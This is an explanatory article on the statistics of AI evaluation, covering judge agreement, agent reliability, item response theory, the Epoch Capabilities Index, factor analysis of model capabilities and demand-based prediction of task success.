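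The same components give the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect, about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For MT-Bench at its usual 80 items, Anand estimated this at 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered were smaller, with a median of 0.17. Some may be real by the standards of the judges each paper used. But Anand's estimate includes disagreement between judges, so there is little reason to expect that a different judge would confirm them.

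### When a model marks the answers

Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, also points to judges as the largest source of error. Three AI judges rated 141 replies as safe or unsafe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design Messing considered cost 120 times as much and gained only about 5% more. MLCommons funded the study, which found a weakness in the usual way of scoring its benchmark.

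Messing and Anand measure different errors. If one judge is equally harsh on every system, the average safety score falls. Messing counts this as error, but Anand doesn't, because it doesn't change which system ranks higher. A regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe in 95% of cases needs Messing's calculation, and a buyer choosing between two systems needs something closer to Anand's.

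More judges would not help on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because answers are marked against a key. Messing found that about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions, so evaluators should add questions first. Prompts accounted for only 2.7%, but that figure excludes a faulty prompt that didn't ask the models to answer with a letter. Many replies to that prompt were cut short, and if Messing had counted them as wrong answers, the share due to prompts would have been 70%.

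Teams that can't afford a full generalizability study can at least check how often two judges agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. About 94% of the AILuminate replies were safe. Two judges who each call 94% of replies safe, at random, will agree about 89% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

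If the two judges agree on 90% of replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and related work, and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. The sample was chosen to cover different kinds of failure, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere.

A panel of AI judges can do worse than one good judge. The same paper describes a study in which a single AI judge agreed with human ratings at a kappa of 0.567, while a panel of three AI models reached only 0.432. Two people agreed with each other at 0.835. Averaging can remove the quirks of individual judges, but it also mixes the best judge's ratings with worse ones. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, Messing found that averaging three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5%.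 Evaluators can check whether a panel helps by comparing the single judge and the panel with a sample of human ratings.

Human ratings can be unreliable too. *Measurement Without Validity* cites another study in which three certified psychiatrists rated AI replies to people with mental health problems. Their agreement was very low (between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect). The likely remedy is a clearer definition of a good reply, since a fourth psychiatrist would probably disagree too.

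### Agents and compounding errors

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database and then changing a booking. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure spoils the task, the agent will finish only 36% of its tasks. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so their failures don't always compound like this, but longer tasks give repeated runs more chances to differ.

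Agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts at 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 tasks, and the second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both try every task five times, the first solves 70 tasks all five times, and the second solves only about 17 all five times (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it can't do, but it couldn't predict when the second would fail.

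Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, asks NIST to measure reliability in its own right. It describes a study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Besides consistency, the study measured robustness (whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and technical faults), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. This may not hold for newer models.

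"Reliability" here is a property of the agent, whereas in psychometrics it is a property of the scores. Evaluators can precisely measure the failure rate of an agent that fails at random, but they need to run it more times than a consistent agent. Marking errors can also make a good agent look unreliable. An agent that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After the Princeton University researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

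The evaluation itself also has several stages, and each can go wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* separates the choice of tasks, the simulation of users and the judging of results, and proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the three:

total validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × judging validity

If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% survives. There is good evidence of problems at each stage. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, presumably because the correct outcome was often to leave the booking unchanged. In a study of τ-bench's retail tasks, agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also matched speakers of African American Vernacular English less closely than they matched speakers of Standard American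 English.

The product of the three terms is much less well supported. The paper presents it as a heuristic, and it could not be calculated for any of the five benchmark configurations examined. The terms are also different kinds of quantity (a share of sound tasks, a gap between simulated and real users, and an agreement coefficient), so it is unclear what their product measures. Errors can cancel, for example when the tasks are too easy and the simulated customers too difficult. Evaluators will learn more by measuring each stage separately and fixing the worst one than by multiplying the three figures.

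### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Three of the benchmarks in that paper use a fixed rule to score answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. A fixed rule gives the same answer the same score every time, so measuring consistency can't reveal its mistakes. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" will always accept the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

Repeated runs can't reveal a wrong answer key or missing content. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech would produce precise estimates of only part of the problem.

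In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, an assessor model made six judgements of how well a system used tools. The judgements passed the usual test of internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.758 against a threshold of 0.70. But the assessor was marking systems down for not using tools in an experiment where the researchers had given them none. The researchers noticed this when they compared scores from the conditions with and without tools, and they rewrote the assessor's questions to account for which tools each system had.

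## Can statistical models reveal the abilities behind the scores?

An AI model that scores 82% on an easy test and another that scores 18% on a hard one may be equally able, but the percentages alone can't show whether they are. Psychometricians address this with item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* presents it as an example for AI evaluators, because they can learn little from average accuracy about why a system succeeds or how its abilities carry over to other tests.

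### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter version of the theory starts from the odds of a right answer, P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the probability of success. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with ability:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Solving for P gives an S-shaped curve:

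P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Suppose a test-taker has ability θ = 1 and the questions have discrimination a = 1.5. On an easy question with difficulty b = 0, the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. On a hard question with b = 2, it is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18%. If the questions discriminated less, with a = 0.5, the same test-taker would have about a 62% chance on the easy question and a 38% chance on the hard one.

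If every question has the same a, the formula becomes the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, a close relative of the mixed models that Keller and colleagues used. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses the Rasch model to put the candidates and questions of an aviation language exam on one scale. A three-parameter version adds the chance of guessing correctly. With four options to choose from, guessing would raise the 18% chance of a correct answer on the hard question to about 39%.

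Nobody knows θ, a or b beforehand, so software searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions.

### Shorter tests and different tests

Evaluators learn most from questions that the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right. The theory expresses this as the information in an answer:

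information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For the test-taker with θ = 1, a question with b = 1 provides 0.56 units, so 20 such questions give a standard error of about 0.30. A question with b = 4 provides only 0.024 units, because the test-taker will almost certainly fail it, and evaluators would need 460 of them for the same precision. An adaptive test therefore picks each question to match the current estimate of ability, and stops when that estimate is precise enough. This reduces the number of questions each test-taker must answer, but someone must first estimate a and b by giving the questions to many test-takers.

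A fixed benchmark can't adapt in this way. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the choice involved in writing 1,000 questions. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark is precise only for models near that level. If the difficulties vary widely, it covers more models but has fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

The theory also connects different tests if some test-takers have taken both. In the opening example, suppose that a third model takes both tests and also scores 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. The logarithm of its odds falls from 1.5 to −1.5, so with a = 1.5 the hard test is 2 units harder. Evaluators can then conclude that the first two models both have an ability of 1, although they took different tests.

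### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the publisher of FrontierMath, uses this method to compare AI models released years apart, since a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as if it were one question. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the two-parameter one, with a benchmark score in place of the probability of a right answer:

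expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026 and used models tested on more than one of them to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slope corresponds to discrimination. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning exercises on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record ECI of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The formula predicts that a model at that level would score about 91% on WeirdML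 and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can no longer separate the strongest models.

Epoch AI used to choose the values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. Early that month it switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) justifies the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* on the grounds that the new method's uncertainty estimates are better founded. The method estimates the noise in each benchmark separately. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

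The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice matters because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which is 6.9 for a score of 99.9% and 4.6 for 99%, and a model with either accuracy could get a perfect result on 100 questions.

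The scores that Epoch AI feeds into the index also vary in quality. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, Epoch AI runs its own tests consistently, but outside results often come from tests that used different scaffolds for different models, which also affects the scores.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, bend the S-shaped curves to compensate, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a steady rise could turn into an accelerating one.

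The index has versions for particular subjects. These keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimate each model's capability from that subject's benchmarks alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these scores can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in programming, because the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace.

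### What a general factor would mean

The ECI is useful only if one number per model summarises most of what the benchmarks have in common. Factor analysis is the usual way to check this. In the simplest case, it assumes that standardised scores on every benchmark depend on one shared factor:

score = loading × factor + error

A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so analysts can calculate the loadings from the correlations. Suppose that benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. The squared loading of A must be 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. The squares (0.81, 0.64 and 0.49) are the shares of each benchmark's variance that the factor explains, and they average 65%.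 If no set of loadings reproduces the correlations well, the analysts add another factor.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of this kind, *g*, for human intelligence in 1904. For AI, a dominant general factor would mean that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one number would predict most of a model's missing scores. It wouldn't mean that the models contain a single general ability, because anything that raises all the scores together, such as more computing power or cleaner training data, would produce the same factor.

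Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. With so few models, the fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0.90 is the usual minimum. The comprehension factor also had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so it may have partly measured model size.

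Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied a much larger sample of 591 language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with a theory of human abilities that separates reasoning, quantitative knowledge and reading, but the data didn't fit that division. A single factor didn't fit well either. They accepted a statistical model with a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. They named the general factor "artificial general ability". Language model size explained about a quarter of its variation.

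Later analyses keep finding a large first factor, but its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), it explained almost 70%, and the analysis retained two smaller factors. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but only 19 models had complete results on its five benchmarks. The same paper found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge.

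A strong first factor doesn't guarantee precise scores for individual models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) estimated that the factor scores for one version of the Hugging Face leaderboard of open models had a reliability of 0.789, which it described as too low for high-stakes decisions.

When researchers add factors, the software finds the groupings but people have to name them, and a construct such as "fluid intelligence" needs evidence of validity like any other. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026) extends the ECI to four dimensions and labels them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and "legacy QA". Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifted by months or years the dates at which AI would overtake various groups of people.

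### Observational scaling laws

Computer scientists reached similar methods through scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns summarises in his Oxford thesis, replaced these inputs with capabilities inferred from benchmark scores.

They collected 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks and used principal component analysis, which compresses many scores into a few weighted combinations. The first combination captured about 80% of the variance and the first three captured 96.7%, so they treated these three numbers as a model's capabilities. Within a family, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, each capability rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

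capability = family's rate × log(computing power) + family's starting level

An S-shaped curve then converts the capabilities into a score on another benchmark. Ruan and colleagues called this an observational scaling law because the capabilities come from observed scores. They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than predictions based on computing power or parameter counts.

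Kearns objects that principal component analysis has no error term. If a benchmark's instructions confuse some models, the method includes that effect in their estimated capabilities. Factor analysis can treat it as error specific to that benchmark.

### Putting size in its place

Kearns, who released his thesis in February 2026, thinks that both methods treat a model's size as ability. Psychologists developed these statistical methods for people, who have no equivalent of a parameter count, so the methods don't account for model size.

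He took his data from the second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tested them all with the same software. When it closed in March 2025, it had results for 4,576 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Kearns dropped 181 with missing results and used the other 4,395 models' scores on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm.

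Ordinary factor analysis gave him one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The analysis did not include model size, yet a curve using only the number of parameters explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor. This is probably because larger models do better on nearly every subtask, and factor analysis attributes such shared variation to its first factor.

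Kearns slightly overstates his result when he calls the factor a proxy for size. Size explained less than half of the factor. When he removed the effect of size from each subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Models of equal size can also differ in their training data and fine-tuning, and these differences could raise or lower many scores at once.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

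capability = weight × log(parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + error particular to the subtask

Size affects the scores only through five capabilities, each with its own weight. A remainder term lets two models of the same size differ in ability. The transformation is the logarithm of (score − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − score), with a shift and rescaling for each subtask. For example, a score of 60% on a subtask with two options becomes ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or −1.39, before the shift and rescaling. The transformation accounts for the S-shaped curve and the chance of guessing correctly.

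With this model, the dominant factor split into three substantial ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One loads most strongly on counting and simple parsing, and rises early as models grow. Another emerges at larger sizes and covers logical steps and sarcasm. The third appears mostly in the largest models and covers tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them.

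Kearns attributes this result to including size, but his own comparison suggests that the transformation produced it. When he fitted a factor model without size to the transformed scores, he got almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%. Much of one factor's apparent dominance therefore came from fitting straight lines to S-shaped relationships.

He compared the two models of the transformed scores on several measures of fit. RMSEA measures approximation error. AIC and BIC reward a model for making the data probable but penalise it for extra parameters.

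| Measure | Factor model without size | Structured capabilities model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The results conflict because the measures assess fit differently. The structured model uses each AI model's size to help predict that model's scores, which improves AIC and BIC. But it also requires size to affect scores only through the five capabilities, which makes its results slightly worse on the other two measures. Both statistical models fit well by the usual standards.

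Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time. He estimated capabilities from the other 18 subtasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models to learn how those capabilities related to the hidden subtask, and predicted how the top 20% would score on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone.

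The structured model's gain over size alone is large, but its gain over Ruan and colleagues' method could easily be due to chance. It was better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and one subtask, about the order of events in time, accounts for 70% of the average improvement. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. His test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test, which is more sensitive, gives a p-value of about 0.18 on his figures.

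### Are AI models a population?

Psychologists who fit these statistical models to people usually want to generalise from a sample to a population. It is unclear what the population of AI models would be. As Kearns points out, companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the field changes so fast that the factors may not be stable from year to year. The size of the general factor also depends on which models evaluators include. In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, all the benchmarks will look closely related, but the same benchmarks may correlate weakly among models of similar size. The ECI has a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI estimates all its values together, so adding new models can slightly change the scores of old ones.

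Open models are also related to one another, because developers often adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. The usual methods treat each version as an independent test-taker. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-copies. Kearns kept all 4,395 of his, which use only 64 architectures. If those architectures formed equal groups with a correlation of 0.5 within each, the 4,395 models would carry about as much information as 126 independent ones. The 3,295-point AIC advantage he found for including size would shrink to roughly 85 points, which would still favour including it. But intervals that assume thousands of independent models would be far too narrow, and p-values far too small.

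Ability estimates can also be wrong when a test-taker fails in an unusual pattern, because item response theory assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone, apart from chance. The test-taker with θ = 1 has a 67% chance of passing the easy question and failing the hard one, and a 3% chance of the reverse. Yet both patterns lead to the same estimated ability, because the two questions have the same discrimination. Language models can fail an arithmetic problem after someone changes the names in it, so the reverse pattern may be more common for them than for people. Evaluators can count how often such patterns occur and reject the statistical model if there are too many. A single scale also suits specialised systems badly. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model that excels in one field may get a low ECI.

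Leaked questions can raise a model's estimated ability. Suppose a model with θ = 1 takes a test on which every question has a = 1.5 and b = 1. It should get 50%. If it memorised a fifth of the answers, it would get 60%, and the estimate would rise to 1.27. When many models have seen the same question, its estimated difficulty instead falls below its difficulty for a model that hasn't seen it. Leaks that affect several benchmarks can even look like a general factor, because they raise all the scores of the models that trained on the leaked material.

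Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other companies do, in which case the ECI would understate the gap between open and proprietary models. To find out by how much, evaluators would need more than the scores in the index. They would have to give both kinds of model newly written questions, as Zhang and colleagues did for school mathematics, and check whether the open models' scores fall more than the proprietary models' scores.

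## Can success on a new task be predicted from what the task demands?

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers, so it can't estimate the difficulty of questions that nobody has answered yet, such as those a hospital or school will ask a chatbot. The chatbot's average benchmark score doesn't help much in predicting whether it will answer a particular question correctly, because a model that solves 80% of a benchmark's problems may be almost certain to solve one of them and almost certain to fail another.

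In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, April 2026; preprint March 2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict success from the text of the question. They rate what each task demands and what each system can do on the same scales, then compare the two. A precedent is the linear logistic test model of 1973, which calculates a question's difficulty from the operations needed to answer it. That model needs data from a whole population of test-takers, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's abilities from its own results alone.

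### Rating tasks and systems

A language model rates each task against 18 written rubrics, giving it a level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ on each. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more ability. Each rubric describes its levels and gives three example questions per level.

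Zhou and colleagues want the levels to mean the same thing whatever systems they test. At level L, there should be more than a 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 10^L succeeds. By that rule, about 3 people in 100 could do a level 2 task and about 3 in 10,000 a level 4 task. Yet the preprint suggests that the Sally–Anne test, which most children can pass by about the age of five, may be level 4 for modelling minds. The child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Annotators assign levels by comparing tasks with the rubrics, not by testing people, so the proportions are at best a rough guide.

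Evaluators rate a system by running it on tasks that already have demand levels. Zhou and colleagues assembled a battery called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), with 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned all 289,944 levels. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the battery, from OpenAI's early Babbage to its reasoning model o1.

For each kind of demand, a falling S-shaped curve is fitted to a model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used to fit that curve. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

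Other demands could distort the curve, so Zhou and colleagues leave out questions that demand more of something else. For example, the point for level 3 in natural science uses only questions with no demand above level 3. They keep ties, so a question at level 4 for both science and logic counts towards both curves, and a model that fails it because of bad logic also gets a slightly lower score for science knowledge.

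The resulting profiles show differences between models that an average score would not show. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering do better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and reasoning about what people believe. The result for reasoning about what people believe is tentative, because it is based on only about 300 questions.

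Zhou and colleagues explain prediction with a toy example. A system's levels on four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2), and a task's demands on them are (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives 1, −2, 3 and 2, so they predict failure and attribute it to the second ability. If that ability rose to 5, or the second demand fell to 1, they would predict success.

This prediction assumes that the other abilities can't make up for the weak one. Zhou and colleagues tried a formula on the real battery that lets them partly do so. It turns each difference into a probability with the S-shaped formula of item response theory (with a = 1), then takes the geometric mean. In the toy case, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and their geometric mean is 52%, which doesn't predict failure. On the battery, this formula's probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average.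 For their main results, Zhou and colleagues therefore use a random forest, a machine-learning method that learns from a model's past results how the ratings combine. Its average error on familiar tasks was about 1 percentage point, but how it reaches a prediction is harder to follow than the subtraction in the toy case.

### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

Atypicality and volume are the two rubrics that don't describe an ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests, so it helps evaluators account for contamination.

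A task's volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions graded as one question demand no more quantitative reasoning than one addition. But the chance of at least one error grows with each addition, as it does with each step an agent takes, so evaluators who ignore volume will underestimate a model's abilities.

A third feature, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and 100% for a good open question. It needs no rubric because a program can calculate it from the number of answer options.

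### Do people agree with the machine's ratings?

Five people also rated a sample of questions, then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters reconsider their judgements after seeing the group's. This produced 900 ratings, or 50 for each rubric. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called r_WG, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what random ratings would produce, and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, slightly higher than the five people's agreement with one another in the preprint (0.83). DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.83 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

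These figures slightly overstate agreement, because it is easy to agree that a question makes no demand. For spatial reasoning, the people and GPT-4o both rated 29 of the 50 questions as 0. When they differed by two or more levels on a question's main demand, GPT-4o always gave the higher level. In one case, it gave a question about fertilisation a 4 for applied science, while the people gave it a 0.

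GPT-4o was both an annotator and one of the 15 models tested, so its annotation errors might fall on the same questions it answered wrongly. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this. The correlation between its disagreements with people and its wrong answers averaged −0.06, although it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across rubrics.

### What popular benchmarks demand

The rubrics also let evaluators check a benchmark's content validity. Zhou and colleagues look for two faults. A benchmark may cover too narrow a range of levels to separate strong models from weak ones, or it may demand abilities its makers didn't mean to test. In the ADeLe battery, three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, and a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logic also makes high demands on most other abilities.

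Zhou and colleagues then rated further benchmarks that people cite in arguments about whether language models can reason:

| Benchmark | Typical level of reasoning | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (reworded school arithmetic) | About 1 | Very little |
| GSM8K | Low | Very little |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 2–3 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| GPQA | About 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
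| OlymMATH, hard set (olympiad-style problems) | Mostly 4 | Knowledge of mathematics, long and unfamiliar problems |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4–5 | Knowledge of mathematics, long and unfamiliar problems |

The table helps explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves almost every GSM8K problem, 61.8% of OlymMATH's easy set and 13.3% of its hard set, so its scores could be used to support either side. The easy set mostly demands reasoning at level 3 and the hard set at level 4, which is around where this model's success drops fastest.

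Salaudeen and colleagues left open whether GPQA scores mostly reflect knowledge. In GPQA's profile, the highest demands are for knowledge of science. GPQA-Diamond, its harder subset, demands still more knowledge but less of some kinds of reasoning. This is evidence against interpreting a GPQA score as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning", as Anthropic did in 2024, but it isn't decisive, because the demand levels describe the questions and not how a model answers them.

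Zhou and colleagues also reinterpret *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed paper that found that reasoning models fail once puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi become large enough, and concluded that the models don't really reason. Zhou and colleagues find that larger puzzles mainly increase volume, while the demand for reasoning stays between about 2 and 4, so they attribute the failures to length. That conclusion depends on treating length as separate from reasoning. Someone who thinks that reasoning includes following a long plan without losing track could accept all the ratings and still agree with the original paper.

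### Predicting success on unseen tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, using the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared these predictors with two "black boxes", which predict success from a question's text but give no understandable reason. One uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a Llama model fine-tuned on the questions. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model tested, while the demand-based predictor took four seconds to train on a laptop chip, not counting the time GPT-4o needed to annotate the questions.

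They scored the predictors with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The averages below give more weight to stronger models. The two black-box rows come from the preprint, in which the demand-based predictor scored almost the same as in the Nature version.

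| Predictor's input | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The demand-based predictor does no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but it loses less accuracy on new material. The predictor based on word embeddings does slightly worse than guessing on unseen benchmarks, probably because it learned features of the wording that meant something else there. The demand-based predictor is also better calibrated. On unseen benchmarks, its probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the black-box predictors.

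The last row is a more demanding comparison, in which Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On unseen benchmarks, that single rating predicted success as well as the fine-tuned model did, and the 19 ratings added only 0.05. Much of the method's predictive power therefore comes from recognising hard questions, although a single difficulty rating can't explain why a model fails.

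The unseen tasks are less novel than the label suggests. MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge that supplies about a third of the battery, counts as 14 tasks, one for each subject, so a predictor may have learned from its physics questions before Zhou and colleagues tested it on the chemistry questions. Unseen benchmarks better represent what a hospital would face, and on them the method did worse with reasoning models. In the preprint, its AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1.

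Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is probably GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which isn't an accuracy and applies to familiar tasks. Accuracy would also be a misleading measure for strong models. Because o1 answered 84% of the battery correctly, a predictor that always forecast success would be right 84% of the time.

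### Human abilities, newer models and longer tasks

Zhou and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from research on people, animals and AI. They left out some human abilities, such as processing speed, that reveal little about machines, and they acknowledge that every such list reflects the culture that produced it. Their results can't show that a language model has these 11 separate abilities. A predictor that used only six of the 19 ratings scored 0.742 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.747 for one that used all 19. The full list is still worth keeping because the most useful ratings differed between families of models and could differ again on new tasks.

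The models are also old. The newest date from around the turn of 2025, and the battery had too few very hard questions to test even the best of those properly. When a strong model succeeds on more than half of the level 5 questions, its ability lies beyond the end of the scale. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight, so the highest ability estimates depend partly on this assumption. They propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+, which would need harder questions.

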